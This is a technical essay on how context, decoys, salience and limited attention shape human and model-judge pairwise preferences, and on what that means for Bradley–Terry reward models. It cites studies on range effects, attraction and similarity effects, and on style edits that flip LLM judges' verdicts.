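The weights people apply when comparing options may also differ from the ones that matter afterwards. Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that focusing affects a decision but not how people later experience the result, since someone who moved to California for the weather rarely thinks about the weather in the Midwest. Similarly, most users of an assistant read a single response and never see the alternative that made its omissions obvious to raters.

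Yeung and Soman tested how an attribute's range interacts with its evaluability, or how easy it is to judge. They asked 120 students to compare two handheld computers, priced at $543 and $441, on a scale from 1 (definitely the cheaper one) to 9 (definitely the more expensive one). The students saw these alongside four other models, with either a narrow or a wide range of both price and quality. The researchers made price hard to judge by splitting it into instalments, surcharges and free accessories, and made it easier for some students by adding a single total. They described quality by screen size and memory, and added an overall rating when they wanted it to be easier to judge.

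| What was easy to judge | Mean preference, narrow range | Mean preference, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Neither | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Price only | 6.27 | 4.53 |
| Quality only | 4.73 | 6.27 |

When one attribute was easier to judge than the other, a wider range moved preferences towards the option that was better on the easy attribute. Differences in the hard attribute seemed smaller against a wide range, while differences in the easy one looked much the same. Each of the eight groups had only about 15 students, but Yeung and Soman report the same pattern in another experiment that used a simple choice between the two products.

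Raters can see length and headings at a glance, but accuracy usually takes work to judge. By analogy, preferences should shift towards length and format when the responses in a pool vary widely in every attribute, and towards accuracy when they vary little. The shift should be smaller for an expert who already has a firm standard for accuracy.

A range can also influence people by giving them information. A rater who doesn't know how serious a small error is may reasonably judge it by the errors in other responses. Bushong and colleagues accept that such inferences contribute to range effects, but doubt that they fully explain them. They cite experiments by Mellers and Cooke, who found range effects even for percentage scores, which people already know run from 0 to 100.

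### Which range does a rater use?

The range a rater has in mind for an attribute could come from the two responses in the pair, from responses seen earlier in the session, or from years of reading. If it comes only from the pair, the rater will judge the same two responses identically in any dataset. If it comes from the session, the judgement can change with the rest of the batch. If it comes from years of reading, it should hardly change when a developer changes the pool of responses.

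The range people expect can affect how they weigh an attribute, even with no other options on offer. Bushong and colleagues asked 492 people to imagine buying a phone that turned out to cost $500. Some had expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the shop. The others had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes. A clerk then offered $5 off for completing a 15-minute survey. In the first group 58% accepted, and 44% did in the second, for whom $5 was a smaller part of the expected price range.

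The closest parallel to an annotation session is a set of gambling experiments by Walasek and Stewart, which Bushong and colleagues also describe. Participants accepted or rejected a long series of gambles with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The range of gains and losses across the series changed how much a dollar lost mattered relative to a dollar gained. A dollar lost counted 2.28 times as much as a dollar gained in one condition with a narrow range of losses, and 0.81 times as much in one with a narrow range of gains. A later study by the same researchers found smaller effects. If raters respond to a batch in this way, the pool of responses can change how they weigh an attribute, even though they see only two responses at a time.

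In the shopping experiment, by contrast, Somerville found little carry-over. The previous choice's price range contributed only about 7% (confidence interval 1% to 18%) to the range people used for the next one. But the product changed with each choice, and the price range for truffles has little bearing on the price of a loudspeaker. A rater who moves from a poem to a tax question may likewise start afresh, while one who marks two hundred solutions to similar maths problems has more chance to build up a range.

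The form of the question may also matter. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that asking for a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost, and that context therefore affects their answers less than it affects choices. A detailed rubric could give raters a comparable standard for accuracy, which a bare request to pick the better response does not provide.

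## Can decoys and middle options affect data made of pairs?

In some experiments, adding an option changes which of two other options people prefer. This effect usually requires at least three options, so it may not matter for data made of pairs.

These effects violate an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which states that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on offer. If options $x$ and $x'$ both belong to two sets $S$ and $T$, then

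$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(x' \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(x' \mid T)}.$$

For example, if twice as many people choose tea as coffee, that should still be true after juice is added to the menu. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets assumes this. It makes each option's chance of being chosen proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, so a new option shrinks all the existing shares by the same factor. Isolated pairs can't test the assumption, because the two responses in a pair are never shown together with a third.

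### Three effects of a third response

Suppose response A scores 6 for accuracy and 4 for tone, response B scores 4 and 6, and raters are evenly split between them. The table shows how a third response, C, can make the split uneven.

| Effect | C's accuracy and tone | How C compares | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction, or decoy | 5 and 3 | Worse than A on both, but more accurate than B | A gains on B |
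| Compromise | 8 and 2 | More extreme than A, which becomes the middle option | A gains on B |
| Similarity | 6 and 4, worded differently | Nearly a copy of A | A loses ground to B |

The similarity effect is the least surprising, since people who like A now split their choices between A and C. The attraction effect is stranger because hardly anyone chooses the decoy. It violates even regularity, a weaker assumption than IIA, under which adding an option never raises the share of an existing one.

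Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated the attraction effect with 153 business students, who chose among products in six categories. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and was rated 50 for quality, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. Only 2% of choices went to decoys, yet adding one raised the share of the product it was meant to help by about 9 percentage points on average. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices.

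The most effective decoys, which added 13 points, widened the range of the attribute on which the favoured product was weak. This fits relative thinking, since a wider range of quality makes the better beer's lead look smaller. But decoys that widened the range further worked no better, so Huber and colleagues concluded that range alone could not explain the effect.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for the choice that is easiest to defend, such as one that beats another option outright or is a sensible middle option. Simonson tested this on 372 students. They chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair 26% of the time when it was the most basic and reliable of three, and 48% of the time when it was in the middle. Across five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share of choices by 17.5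 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

Some of the students expected to justify their choices to their class. The attraction effect was stronger among them, but the compromise effect hardly changed. Preference annotators often have to justify their choices too, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, so decoys might influence them more than they would someone choosing privately.

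### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

The attraction effect once seemed large and easy to replicate, but recent research has raised doubts about its scope, as *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes. Two 2014 papers, one by Frederick, Lee and Baskin and the other by Yang and Lynn, reported failures to replicate it. The effect typically doesn't appear when people taste a drink instead of reading its rating, or when a photograph conveys the quality of a hotel room. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, the effect is common with numerical attributes and usually weaker with pictures. Sometimes it reverses, so that the decoy helps the competitor.

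Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect is reliable when experimenters keep the main features of the original design, as Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) report in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. One important condition is that people can easily compare the decoy with the option it resembles. Later experiments found the effect with partly pictorial options but not with some purely numerical ones, so ease of comparison may matter more than format. Simonson also cites two studies that found the effect outside hypothetical purchases, when people played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

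The attraction effect is probably weak when people read long answers, because written responses rarely come with numbers attached and it takes some work to see that one essay is worse than another in every respect. An exception might be a copy of a response that someone has deliberately made worse, as in the edited pairs described earlier. A rater who sees the original, the damaged copy and an unrelated response together can easily tell that the original is better than the copy, and decoys work best when that comparison is easy.

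### How a third response gets into a pair

A formula in *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate what can happen inside a pair from what can't. It writes the appeal of option $j$ in a set $S$ as

$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_j(k) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(k,l) + \dots,$$

where $v_j$ is the option's own value, $v_j(k)$ is the change caused by another option $k$, and $v_j(k,l)$ is the further change caused by two others together. A decoy $k$ makes $v_j(k)$ positive, and a similar option makes it negative. The compromise effect is a positive $v_j(k,l)$, so it can't occur with only two options in view.

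The term $v_j(k)$ can be present even when only two responses are compared. If a poor response makes a good one look better, the good response wins even more often, and the reward model overestimates the gap between them. But a decoy in the strict sense shifts the preference between two other responses, so the comparison must include at least three.

A third response can have this influence when raters rank several responses at once. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and developers can train on these as if raters had judged each pair alone. Suppose raters who are evenly split between A and B also see C, a decoy for A, and it moves them as much as the average decoy moved the students in Huber and colleagues' study. A then beats B 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, where a point of accuracy adds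 2 to the score, that equals almost a fifth of a point of accuracy. Once the ranking is split into pairs, the record "A beat B" doesn't show that raters also saw C.

If decoys for A and decoys for B are equally common, much of this error cancels out when averaged over many prompts. But they may not be equally common if the pool contains a large model and a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model's answers would often be worse versions of the larger one's and so act as decoys for it, while a model from another family would have no such decoys. Pools with a wide quality spread should contain more of these clearly inferior responses. Narrow pools are more likely to contain near-copies, which cause the similarity effect instead.

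The other way is through memory. Simonson showed some students three products but let them choose between only two. In one case, the choice was between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When students also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours, only 40% did. An option that people can see but not choose can therefore shift the split between two others by 26 points.

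The students could still see the unavailable battery when they chose, whereas an annotator may only half remember a response from a few minutes earlier. Somerville's shoppers moved to a different product each time and carried over little from one choice to the next. The risk is probably greatest when one person judges several pairs for the same prompt, so it should be small in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has only two responses per prompt.

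### Tests on model judges

When a language model is the judge, researchers can cheaply repeat a comparison with a different third response. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, mainly studied how irrelevant features such as an assertive tone sway model judges, but an appendix reports such a test. They took four responses (A, B, C and D) to each prompt from UltraFeedback, had two Llama 3 models rank A, B and C, and then A, B and D, and counted how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

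The order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model when the third response was listed last, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it was listed first. These rates were slightly lower when the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions.

These figures don't show how much of the change was due to the third response, because Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the order reversed when the same three responses were ranked twice. A judge that preferred A to B 91% of the time, regardless of the third response, would give conflicting orders in about 16% of repeated trials by chance. They also did not sort the third responses into decoys, extremes and near-copies, so the results can't show which effect was involved.

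Valkanova and Yordanov tested decoys directly by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. One candidate for a nursing job had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another had the reverse. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. A decoy with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care was worse than the first candidate on both skills, but had more experience of patient care than the second. They repeated the choice for six occupations and averaged the results over every order of the candidates, because the order strongly influenced both models.

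The decoy raised the chance of hiring the candidate it resembled in every occupation for GPT-3.5, and in every occupation except mechanical engineering for GPT-4. The effect appeared there too once the decoy had the same degree as the favoured candidate. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Adding a warning to the prompt that explained the bias and gave an example did not reliably remove the bias.

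Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had earlier obtained less clear results with choices between products in *Instructed to Bias*. For each model, they measured how much a decoy changed the share of the product it was meant to help, first when that product was the more expensive one and then when it was the cheaper one. A real decoy effect should raise the share in both cases, but this didn't happen for any of the seven models in their main comparison. For Flan-T5, for example, the share fell by 18 points in the first case and rose by 20 points in the second, which looks more like a general shift towards cheaper products whenever a third option appears.

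All of these models are old, and the hiring and product experiments used short lists of attributes, the format in which decoys also work best on people. The results show that a third option can affect a model judge's choices, but they are weak evidence about how a current model ranks several long answers. Developers can avoid the problem by showing the judge one pair at a time.

### Near-copies and the number of options

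The similarity effect can make a model's predictions wrong even if no individual changes their mind. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half of people should still choose "dog", and the cat lovers should split between the other two. But a model that satisfies IIA and gives all three answers equal scores must predict one third for each.

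When developers fit such a model to choices among three or more responses, the error can reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of people like one type of answer and 40% like another, and each person sees two answers of the more popular type and one of the other. If the two popular answers split their 60% evenly, each gets 30% of choices, and the less popular answer gets 40%. The less popular answer's fitted score is then higher by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or about 0.29. If people had seen one answer of each type, the more popular one would have scored higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

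Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, a question to which GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that made it choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answers higher. After training on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it tended to prefer the GPT-3.5 answers, and its predictions on new pairs were worse than guessing.

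They also prove when this happens in a simple case with two types of answer and people who care only about the type. With enough data, training favours the unpopular type if the share of people who prefer the popular type is smaller than that type's average share of the answers in sets that contain both types. If a model writes the popular type 80% of the time, that average is 66% in sets of four, so training favours the unpopular type even when 60% of people prefer the popular one. In a pair with one answer of each type, the share is always 50%, so training favours the popular type whenever a majority prefers it.

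Xu and colleagues therefore concede that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO also avoids this failure when the data are pairs. However, near-copies can still affect a pairwise dataset by changing how often each comparison occurs.

Two less common methods fail even with pairs, because they use the probability of a response as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer one with 100. To match the 60:40 split, these methods make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other idea. The model then expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time, since $(10 \times 1.5)/(10 \times 1.5 + 100) \approx 0.13$. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, which usually have more equivalent wordings.

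They suggest that splitting a choice among several responses into pairs could make reward learning more robust, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Their Oppenheimer example shows that the result depends heavily on what raters do. Suppose 100 raters each pick the best of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, and developers record the chosen answer as beating each of the others. The 70 raters who want information each produce one win for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 and two pairs in which both answers come from GPT-4. The 30 who want a short answer each produce three wins for GPT-3.5 over GPT-4. GPT-3.5 therefore wins 90 of the 160 pairs that compare the two models, although most raters prefer GPT-4.

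If the same raters rank all four answers, each of the 70 produces three wins for GPT-4 instead of one. GPT-4 then wins 210 of the 300 mixed pairs, or 70%, which matches what the raters want.

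## What decides a comparison when two responses are nearly equal?

When two responses are nearly equal, minor attributes have more influence because there is no large difference to decide the judgement. The earlier calculations showed that this effect is modest if the weight on each attribute is fixed. The effect may be larger in practice, because people don't consider everything they read and because comparing two responses directly encourages them to find a difference.

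An even split among raters does not always mean a near tie. One response may be much better in a way that is hard to see, or the raters may have strong but opposite tastes.

### Picking a winner anyway

Raters usually name a winner even when they could declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the median pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties. Even among closely matched pairs, the median was 21.1%, so voters picked a winner about four times in five. Many of these choices probably reflected real preferences, since two equally good models can give very different answers to the same prompt.

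Model judges can also change their choice when two responses are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored each response in a pair separately on a ten-point scale. The average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher than the other. When the same judges compared the responses directly, they still chose winners, but on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

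Sometimes the order of the responses decides a close comparison. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand, showing each pair in both orders. Teachers had already compared the texts, which gave a measure of the gap between them. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 96% of pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps and 66% in the quarter with the narrowest. When its choice changed, it nearly always favoured the text it saw first. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, kept its choice for only 9% of pairs in the narrowest quarter.

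Averaging over both orders removes this effect but not a preference for length or tone, because a response has the same length and tone in either position.

### The salient feature model

Bower and Balzano propose that people comparing two items use only the features that stand out. Applied to written responses, their model has four steps:

1. Describe each response by a number for each attribute, on comparable scales.
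2. For each attribute, calculate the variance of the pair's two values. This is a quarter of the squared difference, so the attribute with the largest variance is simply the one that differs most.
3. Keep the $t$ attributes that differ most and ignore the rest.
4. Apply the rater's usual weights to the attributes that remain, and convert the result to a win rate with the Bradley–Terry formula.

If $S$ is the set of attributes kept for a pair, the log-odds that the first response wins are

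$$\sum_{k \in S} w_k d_k.$$

The third step doesn't use the weights, so a rater can ignore an important attribute because the two responses differ little in it. This resembles an extreme form of focusing, whereas relative thinking would reduce the effect of the largest differences.

Suppose a rater uses only the attribute on which two responses differ by the most points, with the earlier weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for format. Response 1 leads by 0.4 points in accuracy but trails by one point in format. If the rater used both attributes, the log-odds would be $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, and Response 1 would win 57% of the time. Because the rater uses format alone, Response 1 wins only 38% of the time. If its lead in accuracy were two points, the rater would use accuracy alone, and Response 1 would win 98% of the time, close to the 97% it would win if the rater used both attributes.

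A narrow pool is therefore a bigger problem with this rater than with one who uses every attribute. If responses always differ less in accuracy than in format, the rater never uses accuracy, and no number of labels can reveal its weight. If they occasionally differ most in accuracy, its weight can be recovered, but Bower and Balzano's bounds imply that doing so takes many more comparisons.

Their main example comes from a study by Kaufman, King and Komisarchik, who showed people the outlines of US legislative districts and asked which of two was more compact. People chose district A over B 100% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These rates don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which A's lead over C equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C. Because B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. Under the model, the 67% and 70% rates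 imply that A should beat B only about 53% of the time.

Bower and Balzano suggest that when people compare A with B or C, the most obvious difference is how far the outline is from convex (roughly, how much it bends inwards). B and C look alike in many respects, so people have to consider every feature. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same feature stands out in both of A's comparisons, yet A won one unanimously and the other only 70% of the time.

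It also suggests that raters may consider two responses carefully when they are similar in every respect, but that one obvious and trivial difference may decide the judgement when they are otherwise similar. The rule of always keeping the top $t$ attributes does not distinguish these two cases.

The district data give the salient feature model some support. In 17 of 48 sets of three districts, the choice rates broke the rule that A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. Twenty pairs also appeared in data where people ranked several districts at once, and in four of them the district that usually won the direct comparison was usually ranked lower. Bower and Balzano fitted their model and the ordinary one to 5,150 comparisons, and theirs matched people's rankings better on six of seven test sets. On one of them, its average rank correlation was 0.48, against 0.20 for the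 ordinary model.

The salience model did no better on a second dataset, in which people judged which of two shoes was more comfortable, sporty, open or pointy. The dataset included hard comparisons, such as between two slippers, where one might have expected a salience rule to help. Neither dataset involved reading, so the model is a plausible but untested account of how raters judge long responses.

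### Close in value or hard to see

A large difference can go unnoticed, such as a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that one response beats another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, which a rater would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ is how much of that difference affects the judgement. The default $\eta$ covers influences that don't depend on the true difference, such as the order of the responses or a familiar layout. The equation is a simplification motivated by the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop gathering information when it takes more effort than it is worth. The harder a difference is to check, the lower $\beta$ is.

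The table shows three pairs that would produce the same labels.

| Pair | Default $\eta$ | Attention $\beta$ | True difference $\Delta$ | Log-odds | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| First is much better, but this is hard to see | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 55% |
| First is much worse, but looks better | 0.4 | 0.05 | −4 | 0.2 | 55% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model would treat all three as near ties. More labels would measure the 55% more precisely, but would not show which row is correct. Xing proves that for any proposed true values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly. Assuming there are no defaults helps only partly, because any values that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair would still fit, given suitable levels of attention.

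Learning from pairs like these also takes many labels. Suppose the log-odds are either 0.2 or −0.2, depending on which response is better. By Xing's lower bound, finding the better one with at most a 5% chance of error takes more than 80 labels. This is true whether the responses are close in quality or the difference between them is hidden.

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank a worse response higher, even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A might be a long derivation that reaches the right answer on its last line, B a short response that gives it at once, and C a response with a wrong answer. The error in C is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A.

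| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 120 comparisons in total and B wins about 128. When every pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first because raters can easily see its advantage over C, although most prefer A to B. This is one case of a general problem with fitting a single score to preferences that no single score can represent.

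### Evidence that attention is limited

If one score per model explained all the votes on Chatbot Arena, the log-odds around any loop of models would sum to zero. In the example above, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $0.4 + 2 - 0.4 = 2$. Xing measured how much of the variation in real votes has this cyclic form, which no set of scores can reproduce. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where cycles arose only by chance (p = 0.008).

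The departure from a single score is therefore real but small. It also became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that uneven attention is only one possible cause, because the votes pool many people and many prompts. If one model is best at code and another at poetry, cycles could appear even if every voter noticed everything.

Xing's second case study uses data from a simpler task, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as much as others'. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore carried some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried almost none. Xing suggests that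 annotation platforms release response times to help separate near ties from large differences that raters failed to resolve. This may not work for hidden errors, because a rater who never notices a wrong dose has no reason to slow down. The bar task had no hidden errors of this kind.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recorded what 300 annotators read while judging 1,000 pairs of responses, by blurring the text until the annotator moved the mouse over it. Annotators often decided before they finished reading, and they mostly skipped words near the ends of responses. On average they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. They could easily have missed an error or a useful caveat in a last paragraph.

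Annotators who reread text agreed with each other more often, while those who switched back and forth between the two responses agreed less. Annotators reread no more often when the responses were similar in meaning, so similarity did not seem to prompt extra care. The blurred display may have changed how people read, and some complained that it slowed them down.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that pairwise preferences among answers to clinical cases favoured longer responses and were negatively associated with ratings on safety-critical qualities. Long case descriptions led to many more failures on accuracy and harmlessness, but the negative association appeared for short ones too. The judges may have missed large differences in safety because they were hard to see, or they may have noticed the risks and given more weight to detail.

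### Irrelevant edits that change the winner

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a feature irrelevant to the criterion could decide a comparison. They had a language model rewrite responses in an assertive style (confident and authoritative), a prolix style (dense and technical), and a sycophantic style (extremely polite and accommodating). They instructed the model to leave facts and figures unchanged, including any mistakes.

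Four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters then judged the responses in two ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw two responses in both orders and could choose either or declare a tie. In absolute scoring, it rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions with answers from six models. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing one, and asked the judges again. The table shows how often the rewritten answer then won.

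| Edit to the losing answer | Pairwise comparison | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Prolix | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| Sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its pairwise preference in 37.8% of cases, and the 3-billion-parameter one in 32.8%. Not all of these flips are errors, because some users may reasonably prefer a more confident answer to an open question. Comparing them with flips after a neutral rewrite would show how many were due to the particular style.

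The other experiment used 400 prompts for which comparisons had a correct verdict. Each prompt included three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the researchers told the judges to consider only these instructions. When both responses followed all three and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. The absolute scores were identical in 85% to 93% of these cases, depending on the judge, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

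Tripathi and colleagues also paired a fully correct response with one that broke one, two or three of the instructions (severity levels 1, 2 and 3). Without any edits, both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring identified the correct response, most reliably at the higher levels. When the researchers made the faulty response assertive, which was irrelevant to its correctness, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially at levels 1 and 2, where the quality gap was smaller. Absolute scoring remained about as accurate as before.

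When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the ranking based on pairwise judgements. The ranking based on absolute scores changed less.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that pairwise comparison strengthens model judges' preference for long and authoritative responses. They reduced this effect by having the judge reason about each response separately before comparing the two.

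The same thing happens with sound. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six models that judge the quality of recorded speech. They changed one property of a recording at a time, so the two recordings in a pair were otherwise almost the same. All five models that could make pairwise comparisons favoured the version made 6 decibels louder, on average 57.8% of the time (counting a tie as half a win). Human listeners also favoured it, 61.2% of the time.

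The judges differed more from listeners when comparing a plain sentence with a wordier one that meant the same thing. The judges preferred the wordier version 71% of the time, while listeners preferred it 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Adding silence to the plain recording or repeating its words did not make it win, so the judges were not simply rewarding duration. Separate scores showed no consistent preference for the wordier version. The written explanations rarely mentioned the property that the researchers had changed, so they did not reveal the cause.

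### Disagreement and secretly swapped choices

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, and factual or other errors to 14% and 24%.

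Most of these annotators were probably not guessing. In 11% of all pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other, some annotators considered one response significantly better while others considered the other significantly better. Pooling the labels makes such a pair look like a near tie, even though these annotators saw a clear difference. Pooling can also hide which attribute caused the disagreement. If half of raters give length a weight of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the fitted weight is zero, even though length affects every judgement. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not distinguish pairs with such disagreement well from pairs on which annotators agreed, and scored the two responses about as far apart in both.

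The reasons annotators give may not reveal what decided a comparison. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. In 91% of these 200 cases, the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it for being specific and accurate.

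This makes a plausible written reason weaker evidence of what drove a preference, including the justifications in datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants saw only one response on the page and had to remember what they had picked, and some of their justifications described the response they had actually chosen.

Wu also told fifteen model judges that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine corrected this almost every time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Wu reports that judges accepted the false claim more often when their preference was weak. But Wu counts a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, which is a poor measure of how close the judge thought the responses were.

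### Is the sensitivity worth having?

Pairwise comparison is popular partly because it can detect real differences that are too small to change a score. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference gap was small and 94.1% where it was large.

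Many ties between separately scored responses therefore hide real differences. Absolute scores rarely flipped on MT-Bench, perhaps partly because they are less sensitive to every difference between responses, including quality. However, the reference labels may share some of the judge's preferences, in which case agreement with them overstates the judge's accuracy.

These results are compatible with the distractor experiments because the two studies selected opposite kinds of pair. Tripathi and colleagues measured ties on pairs with no relevant difference, where choosing a winner was always a mistake, while Landesberg's 3,662 pairs all differed according to the reference, which made a tie always wrong. A real dataset contains both kinds, and the labels don't show which is which. Even at 66.3% accuracy, about a third of the judgements on small gaps are wrong, and a shared preference for length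 or confidence could bias many of those errors in the same direction.

Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to an overall ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a label changes the log-likelihood by the size of the score gap, so a reversal in a near tie hardly matters. Gemma-3-4B rarely kept its choice on close pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, about the same as the ranking from the far more consistent GPT-5.4-nano. They conclude that a judge that gets clear cases right and breaks close ties by length is much better than one that does the reverse.

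Wu's experiments with reward models suggest the opposite. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score margins, the reward model learned almost nothing. When Wu reversed those on the 30% with the largest margins, it still learned most of what it had with the original labels. This may be because Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Wu also found that scores correlated more strongly with length as more labels became wrong, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when a random 30% were reversed.

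Brocai and Becker's argument also relies on some pairs having wide gaps in quality. If every response comes from the same strong model, most pairs may be close, leaving few clear cases to outweigh a habit of choosing the longer response. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as people compare models of similar strength. For speech, Huo and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores alongside pairwise judgements. Doing the same for text would help identify pairs where a judge chose a clear winner but gave both responses the same score. Those pairs are the most worth checking for an irrelevant difference.

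## When does the choice of pairs change the reward model's ranking?

Suppose context has no effect on raters, so they prefer response A to response B at the same rate in every dataset. Two reward models trained on different sets of pairs may still rank A and B in opposite orders. Whether this can happen depends mainly on whether one score per response can reproduce all of the raters' preference rates.

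### When the pairs make no difference

The choice of pairs doesn't matter if the Bradley–Terry model is true, the reward model is flexible enough to fit it, and the data are unlimited. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A team that never compares A with C will therefore get the same scores as a team that compares all three pairs. The pairs only need to be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. If a dataset compares A only with B, and C only with D, it contains no evidence about whether A is better than C.

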